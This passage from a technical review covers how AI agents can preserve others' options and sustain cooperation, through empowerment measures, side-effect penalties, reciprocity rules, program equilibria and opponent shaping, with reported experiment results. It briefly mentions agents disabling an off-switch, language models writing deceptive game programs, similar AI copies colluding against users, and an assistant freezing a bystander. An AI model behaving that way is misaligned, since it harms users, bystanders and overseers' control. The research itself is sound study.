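The same formula can detect this harm if R describes what the person can reach by their own actions. The system then needs to model the person's abilities, including their height, strength, keys and passwords, but not their plans. In a 2024 follow-up, Alamdari and colleagues suggest a related reward based on the probability that others can start the next task they attempt.

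### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an actor can influence what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition:

E(s) = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

A is a sequence of actions of a chosen length, and S is the state that follows. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all the ways the actor could choose its actions.

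Suppose a person can walk to any of eight rooms, and each route reliably leads to one room. If they are equally likely to choose each room, an observer who doesn't know their route has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about where they will end up, while an observer who knows the route has none. The person's empowerment is the difference, 3 bits. If a robot blocks the only doorway to four of the rooms, the person can reach only the other four, and their empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

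A person can experience varied outcomes without controlling them. If a robot pushes a wheelchair user into one of eight rooms at random, whatever the user does, the user's actions give no information about which room they will end up in. The uncertainty about the room is 3 bits whether or not the actions are known, so the user's empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about reachability in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. A state can remain accessible to someone only because another actor brings it about.

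Empowerment also differs from welfare. In the standard game, the co-player can choose between two outcomes whether the system cooperates or defects, so its empowerment is 1 bit either way. The system's defection still lowers the co-player's payoff by 2 points. Preserving empowerment therefore protects others from blocked doors and missing tools, but not from losses that leave their number of available outcomes unchanged.

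### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, with a block on each side that only the assistant could move. They used 100 random goals to compare this assistant with others that tried to infer the person's goal.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
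|---|---|---|
| Chose between two possible goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Chose between two possible goals, without the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants sometimes moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved again. The empowering assistant was slower but never caused this deadlock. Inference was better when the list of goals was short and correct.

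The same team then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an automated copilot. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the copilot used a rough substitute, the variation in the craft's final position over ten random simulated flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained only on the game's rewards. Participants also found parts of the task easier with the empowerment copilot, although they did not report significantly more control after a correction for multiple comparisons. When the experimenters gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the person from landing, because a landed craft has few options left.

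Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to give another agent, the leader, more choices. They measured choice by the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps, or by the entropy of its future state. In one grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so that the leader could reach an apple. In another, the apple was at the end of a corridor, and helpers that looked only a step or so ahead blocked the entrance because the leader would have fewer choices inside. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to the future did not block it.

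For larger games, the researchers used a simpler measure, the entropy of the leader's next action. It worked well in practice, although it is a strange thing to maximise, since a leader with one clearly best move scores low and a helper could raise the score by keeping the leader undecided. In a foraging game, the leader collected about as many apples with a helper trained this way as with one rewarded for the apples themselves. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the entropy measure changes at every step, while captures are rare.

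Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Much of a program is predictable, and typing those parts gives a programmer little influence on the result. The researchers took programs that people had written and trained the assistant to continue them only as far as the text was predictable enough to another language model. The assistant therefore tends to stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions, so they may have preferred it partly because it interrupted less.

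*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that training a model on people's ratings may not reliably stop it from disempowering them if the ratings mostly reflect how satisfied people are at the time. It proposes using empowerment as an explicit training signal.

### When helping one person restricts another

An assistant that empowers its user can take options away from others. Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

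| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants were not always worse, since an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help its user without getting in the bystander's way. But when the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, it did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander as interference. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this because it already modelled the bystander as moving at random.

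These rates also depend on the choice of baseline. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. It would not count as harm if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

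A plain sum also allows an assistant to take one person's last options if someone else gains enough. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that limits such trades. They define a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over the goals g that the person might have.

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. Squaring it rewards reliability. Two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The power of a group is then

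P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people.

The number ξ sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. Suppose ξ = 1, Ana can reach eight rooms, and Ben can reach two.

| Change | Ana's rooms | Ben's rooms | Group power P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Ana loses half her rooms | 4 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Ben loses half his rooms | 8 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Ben loses half his rooms and Ana gains unlimited rooms | Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

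Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, recommend ξ of at least 1 so that no gain for Ana can make up for Ben losing his last choice. Their robot also favours better actions without always choosing the best, in case the measure is flawed. The 2026 paper supports the objective with proofs and simple examples and leaves larger tests to future work.

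### When every action affects someone

In a shared environment, almost everything an agent does changes what someone else can do. A robot that takes a lift delays whoever wanted it next. A strong enough penalty for such effects may stop the agent from doing anything useful.

Turner and colleagues' agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. It can then pursue none of its auxiliary goals, so every Qᵢ falls to zero and the penalty is exactly λ. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Because the method penalises every change, it also discourages help. Applied to other people's options, it would penalise unlocking a door for someone much as it would penalise locking them out.

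Counting only losses leaves the agent free to help others, but removes the protection against it disabling its off-switch. Another option is to adjust the penalty's weight, λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable and how many are acceptable. Setting λ, like setting a caring coefficient, therefore requires a judgement about how much loss to others a task is worth.

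### Options nobody wants

Empowerment gives a kitchen and a broom cupboard equal weight. If a robot locks the kitchen and opens a cupboard, the person can still reach eight rooms, so their empowerment is still 3 bits. Relative reachability, measured by what the person can reach, penalises the loss of the kitchen because gains elsewhere do not cancel it, but it would penalise the loss of a cupboard just as much.

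Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback. Heitzig and Potham hope to extract a list of plausible human goals from language models. Both proposals again require some knowledge of what people want, but it is easier to learn that people generally need kitchens than to learn which person is currently hungry. Du and colleagues propose an assistant that helps with a specific goal when it is confident about that goal and preserves options when it is not.

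### Wider options for a hostile actor

Giving people more power to pursue their aims also helps those who want to harm others. If an assistant maximises only one person's empowerment, its objective gives it no reason to object when that person uses their power against others. Counting everyone's empowerment helps, because the victims' losses then matter, but it does not always give the right answer.

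Suppose a visitor asks a robot for a master key that would increase the visitor's options from two to eight and cut each resident's from four to two. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, and counting only these immediate effects, the robot refuses if there are two residents, because P falls from 0 to −0.17. With one resident, P rises from 0.42 to 0.68, so the robot hands over the key. This happens because the visitor started with less power and the formula ignores who lives there.

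A robot that looks further ahead might predict that the visitor will lock the resident out for good, which would count heavily against giving up the key. Its model of human behaviour can also include social norms, such as not entering other people's homes. But Heitzig and Potham's robot is designed to form no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, which makes it hard to treat a known burglar differently from a guest. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers avoided this difficulty in the game of tag because the experimenters had specified whose choices to widen.

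## Reciprocity and conditional cooperation

An agent that reciprocates, treating a co-player well or badly according to how that co-player has behaved, is harder to exploit than one with a fixed caring coefficient. Reciprocity also gives a selfish co-player a reason to cooperate, so the agent does not need partners who care about it.

### Why repetition helps

Suppose two players repeat the standard game, and after every round there is a probability δ of another. Both follow a rule called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If neither breaks the rule, each can expect a total of

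2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A player that defects gets 3 at once and then 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ ½. A player who defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round. When δ is one half, there is one later round on average, so the gain and the expected loss are equal. Lasting cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even between selfish players, if the chance of another round is at least one half.

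The players must not know which round is the last. If they know that the game ends after round ten, nothing deters them from defecting in round ten. Since both will defect in round ten anyway, nothing deters them in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Cooperation is only one of many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, players can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. The payoffs must be achievable through some pattern of play, and each player must get more than it could guarantee itself against a co-player trying to minimise its payoff. In the standard game, that guaranteed amount is 1 point per round.

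Some of these equilibria are bad for one or both players. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium for every δ. Extortion can also be an equilibrium. For example, a co-player might defect in every third round, insist that the system always cooperate, and threaten to defect forever if it refuses. If the system accepts, it averages 1.33 points per round and the co-player averages 2.33. Accepting is the system's best response if δ is above about 0.83.

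The theorem thus shows that cooperation is possible but not how to reach it, and learning agents may well fail to do so. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that giving agents a memory of past play does not remove the equilibria in which both agents always defect. Even in a very simple repeated dilemma, learners can be drawn to those equilibria more strongly than to cooperative ones.

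### Tit-for-tat

Grim trigger defects forever once the co-player has defected, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. A co-player that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so δ must again be at least one half to deter this. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, and over ten rounds it earns 9 points, one fewer than an agent that always defected would earn in its place.

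Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Each submitted program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63, even though entrants to the second could study the result of the first. According to Axelrod, it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated, forgave, did not try to outscore its partner, and was simple.

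In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which could break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Both strategies did well because the average entry cooperated 75% of the time.

The researchers then added 209 other strategies. Strategies produced by machine learning took most of the top places. They cooperated with each other but apparently exploited weaker players. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Tit-for-tat is therefore a good choice among other reciprocators, but not the best in every population.

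### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. Each then averages 1.5 points instead of 2. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long enough game, the average is 1.5 no matter how rare mistakes are. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the original tournament a 1% chance of going wrong, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten.

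Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with probability g. Too much generosity invites exploitation, and the standard game shows where the limit lies. A defection gains the co-player 1 point now and lowers the chance that the agent cooperates next round from 1 to g. The agent's cooperation is worth 2 points to the co-player, so the expected loss is 2δ(1 − g). Defecting does not pay as long as this is at least 1, which means

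g ≤ 1 − 1 / (2δ).

If another round is almost certain, the agent can forgive up to half of all defections. The limit falls to 44% when the probability of another round, δ, is 0.9, and to zero when δ is ½. The table shows average payoffs per round in a very long game where every move has a 1% chance of going wrong.

| Agent's rule | Agent, with a copy of itself | Agent, against a constant defector | The defector |
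|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.99 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| Forgive half of defections | 1.98 | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| Forgive one defection in ten | 1.92 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Always defect | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Forgiving half of all defections leaves a partner that always defects about as well off as one that cooperates, so an agent that expects to meet defectors should forgive less. Forgiving one in ten restores most of the lost cooperation and still makes defection unattractive.

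*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) discusses two other lenient rules. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a co-player can safely defect every other round and average 2.5 points. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (2 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). If one of two players using this rule defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But against a constant defector, the rule cooperates every other round and averages only 0.5 points.

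### Reputation

Direct reciprocity works only if the same players meet again. With indirect reciprocity, other actors treat an agent according to how it has treated third parties. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of online buyers who check a seller's ratings.

The calculation is similar to the one for repeated play. Suppose an agent is certain to meet a new partner next, and that partner will cooperate unless they hear that the agent defected this time. If news of a defection reaches the new partner with probability q, defecting gains the agent 1 point now and loses it 2q points later, on average. Cooperating is better if q is above one half.

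Reputation also requires a shared view of what counts as bad behaviour. If observers record only whether an agent defected, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat looks like a cheat too, and others may then refuse to cooperate with it. Tewolde suggests that the lack of a shared norm may partly explain why reputation helped language models less than repeated play did. Reputation does not deter agents that can discard their record by returning under a new name.

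### Recognising defection without labels

All these rules work only if an agent can tell when a co-player has defected. In most environments, actions are not labelled as cooperation or defection. A driver who changes lanes may be cutting in or making room, and a colleague who takes the last box of parts may not know that anyone else needs it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that looks at what the partner gains instead of which action it takes. During training, the agent learns a cooperative pair of policies, which maximise the two players' total reward, and a selfish pair, in which each player maximises its own. When it meets a partner, it follows these steps:

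1. Play the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's actions, simulate many continuations of the game from that action, and many from the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. In both cases, assume that everyone cooperates afterwards.
3. Add the difference in the partner's average reward to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, play the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. Then reset the total and go back to cooperating.

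In the standard game, a partner gains 1 point by defecting and loses 1 point in each round of mutual defection, so two rounds of punishment are enough.

The researchers tested the agent in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Defecting in the standard game produces the same gain and loss. The researchers compared the agent with three other rules, including a version of grim trigger that became permanently selfish as soon as its partner's action differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen.

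| Agent's rule | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a selfish partner, compared with being selfish too | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Measures the partner's gains | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim trigger behaved almost exactly like a selfish agent, because it treated harmless differences, such as a partner taking another route to its own coin, as defections. The agent that measured gains could ignore these differences. It was also the only one of the four agents that made it in its partner's interest to cooperate, and a partner that was still learning came to cooperate with it.

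A partner can still exploit this agent to some extent, because it offers to cooperate again after every punishment, however often the partner has defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last. The simulations also take a lot of computation, and the agent has to know which outcome counts as cooperative. The outcome with the highest total reward is a natural choice in a symmetrical game like Coins, but in other games partners may disagree about how to divide the gains.

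In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reciprocate during play. When these agents learned alongside selfish ones, the whole group reached more cooperative outcomes in both a two-player game and five-player dilemmas.

### Returning a partner's concern

An agent can also reciprocate its partner's attitude instead of individual moves. In *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, Damer and Gini (2008) had two agents play 1,000 different games against each other. In each game, both agents chose among 16 moves with random payoffs between 0 and 1. Because the moves had no labels and the game changed every time, an agent could not play tit-for-tat by copying its partner's last move.

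Each agent had an "attitude", a coefficient usually between −1 and 1 for how much it cared about the other agent's payoff. It played a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs adjusted for both agents' coefficients. When both coefficients were positive, both agents earned more in the original game than two indifferent agents did.

The agent estimates its partner's coefficient by keeping 200 guesses. Each guess covers how much the partner cares about the agent, how much the partner thinks the agent cares in return, and how the partner chooses when a game has several equilibria. After every move, the agent keeps mainly the guesses that made that move likely and changes them slightly, or by more when its predictions have been poor. It then sets its own coefficient to the estimate plus 0.1. The extra 0.1 lets two agents that start out indifferent become more cooperative together, which they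 could not do if each only matched the other's coefficient.

Asking the partner for its coefficient would not work, because an indifferent partner gains by claiming to care, and the agent loses if it believes the claim.

The method never gives up on a hostile partner and always treats it slightly better than its behaviour warrants. It works best in games where moves reveal small differences in attitude. In the standard game, every agent with a coefficient below one half defects, so an observer cannot tell an agent with a coefficient of 0.4 from a hostile one. Damer and Gini's agent and Lerer and Peysakhovich's both need to know the partner's payoffs, so outside the laboratory they would face the difficulties of inferring what others want.

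### Programs that read each other's code

Even in a single round, a player can make its move depend on the other's if it can see how the other will decide. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a computer program that can read the other program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2 points. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so neither player can gain by switching, and the two programs form a program equilibrium.

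Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem for such programs. Any payoffs the players can produce are possible in equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could secure against the others' worst threats. Programs can therefore achieve in one round outcomes that otherwise require repeated play, but the players still have just as many equilibria to choose from.

Cooperating only with programs whose code exactly matches one's own is a fragile strategy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, although the comment does not change how the program behaves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that avoid this problem by looking for a mathematical proof about their opponent.

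One such program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cannot be exploited, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. Two of these programs cooperate with each other if they search long enough. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can itself establish that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can establish this about a statement can also prove the statement, so the proof exists for both programs to find.

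A program can also simulate its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that simply simulated each other would never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent does against it. The chain of simulations then eventually ends in an act of cooperation, which each program copies in turn. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs respond identically to opponents that behave identically, so an extra comment in an opponent's source code does no harm.

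Real agents rarely have such complete access to each other. A company may let others query its model without showing them the weights, and nobody can currently prove much about what a large neural network will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that receive only partial information about each other. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population.

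A player must also be bound by the program it shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that someone who displays a cooperative intention may still gain by ignoring it. Readable code can also be misleading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and some of the strategies were cooperative and others deceptive.

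### Cooperation between similar agents

Two copies of the same AI model may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. If they make the same decision whenever they face the same problem, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation is better for both.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating here, because that action would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory is concerned only with an action's effects. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so each copy still gets 1 point more by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed supporters.

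Designers can partly avoid this dispute. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), principals choose policies for their agents, and each agent sees a measure of how much the two policies differ before it acts. If one principal chooses a less cooperative policy, this measure changes, which can cause the other agent to defect. Cooperation can therefore be an ordinary equilibrium between the principals.

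*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models agents that reason from similarity directly. An agent considering a switch from defection to cooperation assumes that a similar co-player will make the same switch with probability b. In the standard game, it expects 2b points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if b is above one half. The threshold is the same for repetition and reputation, because in each case an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 if its partner cooperates.

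The researchers then told nine language models that their co-player's decision-making was between 0% and 100% similar to theirs. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, the models behaved very differently from each other:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
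- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, but stopped cooperating as the score approached 100%.
- GPT-4o mixed both moves at every level.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about total welfare, so their behaviour looks like conditional cooperation rather than care for a relative. Some models also responded to the stakes much as the formula predicts. When the researchers made a partner's cooperation worth 3 or 7 points more, the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%.

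A similarity score protects an agent only if it predicts what the co-player will do, and the models were poor at judging whether it did. In a further test, five of the models were told what the score measured. It made little difference whether the score measured moral judgement, personality or scientific knowledge. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally discounted scores that came from coin tosses or dice, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%.

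The models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers differed so much that they almost always defected when shown the measured similarity. When they instead judged similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they rated it much higher and cooperated much more.

A hostile agent could fake a high score and get 3 points while its partner gets 0. Even accurate scores carry a risk, because similar agents may collude against their users or third parties, as Kundu and colleagues warn.

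## Influencing how other actors learn

Besides reciprocating what a co-player has done, an agent can choose its actions to influence what the co-player learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the co-player is often a partner.

### Why independent learners defect

In the standard game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the agent cooperates in a share p of rounds and the co-player in a share q, their average payoffs are

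agent: 1 − p + 2q

co-player: 1 − q + 2p.

A typical learning agent plays a batch of games, then slightly changes each number in its policy in the direction that would have raised its own payoff. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) calls such an agent a naive learner because it treats the co-player's policy as fixed. In a single round, a naive learner always gains by lowering p, its probability of cooperating, so two naive learners end up defecting.

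Repetition makes cooperation possible, but naive learners still tend to miss it. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability c after the co-player has defected, and with probability c + m after the co-player has cooperated. The number m measures how strongly it reciprocates. To keep things simple, suppose the co-player cooperates with the same probability q in every round. In a long game, the agent then cooperates in a share c + mq of rounds, and the payoffs become

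agent: 1 − (c + mq) + 2q

co-player: 1 − q + 2(c + mq).

The co-player gains 2m − 1 points for each unit it adds to q, so it learns to cooperate if m is above one half. But a naive agent treats q as fixed, so it sees a higher m only as cooperating more often, which loses it points. It therefore lowers both c and m towards zero, which removes the co-player's only reason to cooperate. Once both players always defect, neither can gain by changing its policy slightly.

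### Looking one step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, usually shortened to LOLA, has the agent imagine the co-player's next learning step and maximise its own payoff after that step. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns. A naive co-player changes its policy by η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of its steps. The LOLA agent therefore tries to maximise

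V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂).

For small steps, this is approximately V₁ plus the co-player's step multiplied by ∂V₁/∂θ₂. The agent can influence the step through θ₁, so it changes its policy in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive learner's update. The added term has three factors:

- η is how far the co-player moves each time it learns.
- ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy changes.
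- ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much a change in the agent's policy alters what the co-player will learn.

In the example with m and q, the naive term for m is −q, the agent gains 2 − m for each unit of extra cooperation, and the last factor is 2. The total is

−q + 2η(2 − m).

If the co-player cooperates half the time, η is 0.25 and the agent does not yet reciprocate, a naive learner's update for m is −0.5 and LOLA's is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the LOLA agent learns to reciprocate. It still lowers c, because unconditional cooperation does not affect what the co-player learns. An agent with a high m and a c of zero plays roughly tit-for-tat. In a single-round game, the co-player's move cannot affect the agent's, so the added term is zero and LOLA also defects.

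The experiments subtracted 3 from the standard game's payoffs, and the figures here add it back. Two naive learners earned an average of 1.02 points a round, and two LOLA agents earned 1.94, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it earned 1.72 and the learner earned 1.46, so both did better than two naive learners playing each other. An agent that assumed its co-player used LOLA gained nothing from that assumption.

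LOLA has to know or estimate the co-player's policy, payoffs and way of learning. In the Coins game, where taking the other player's coins harms that player, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour. Naive learners took coins of either colour. *COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent assumes its co-player is naive, which is wrong when both use LOLA. It describes their behaviour as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped.

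### Advantage Alignment

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) produce a similar effect without imagining the co-player's learning step. They assume the co-player tries to maximise its own return and chooses better actions more often, according to the same exponential formula used to model a noisily rational person.

An action's advantage is how much better the expected return is after that action than the average from the same state. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t, A₁(t), with

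A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A₁(k), summed over earlier steps k] · A₂(t).

The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent, with more weight on recent steps. A₂(t) measures how good the current actions are for the co-player. The number β sets the strength of the effect, and γ is the discount factor. The added term changes the probability of an action as follows:

| | Action helps the co-player | Action harms the co-player |
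|---|---|---|
| Game has gone well for the agent | More likely | Less likely |
| Game has gone badly for the agent | Less likely | More likely |

Reciprocity works because the co-player learns from how the agent responds. If the co-player has just done something good for the agent, the agent should help it now, because the co-player will repeat the action more often if good results follow. After bad treatment, the agent should withhold help so that the co-player becomes less likely to repeat that too.

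The number that multiplies A₂(t) acts as a caring coefficient that changes with the agent's experience. If only immediate payoffs count in the standard game, the agent learns to cooperate when this number is above one half, the same threshold as for a fixed coefficient. Unlike an agent with a fixed coefficient, this agent can treat cooperators and defectors differently.

Advantage Alignment suits large models because it needs only a small change to ordinary training. It multiplies a few estimated payoffs and needs derivatives only of the agent's own policy. LOLA, by contrast, needs second derivatives, which are noisy to estimate, and its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment requires the co-player's rewards during training, but the trained agent can play without seeing them. With more than two players, the agent adds up the advantages of all its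 co-players, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. The researchers also tested five copies of an agent alongside two exploiters in a game where apples stop growing back if the players eat too many. The agents scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and no other method scored above 0.94. The copied agent was the best of ten the researchers trained, so a typical training run would produce a lower score.

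Such results can also be difficult to reproduce. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left Advantage Alignment out of a tournament because their version failed a check against the published results.

### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with habits learned from human text and from training to be helpful, so they might avoid the mistakes of small networks that start from nothing. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with three repeated games:

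- In the prisoner's dilemma, they labelled the moves A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise the game.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
- In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before making their requests, and see each other's hands afterwards.

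Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

One remedy is to train each agent on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to a caring coefficient of 1. The table compares this with ordinary training and Advantage Alignment in Trust-and-Split, where the best possible average is 50 points a round for each player. All agents started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

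| Training | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

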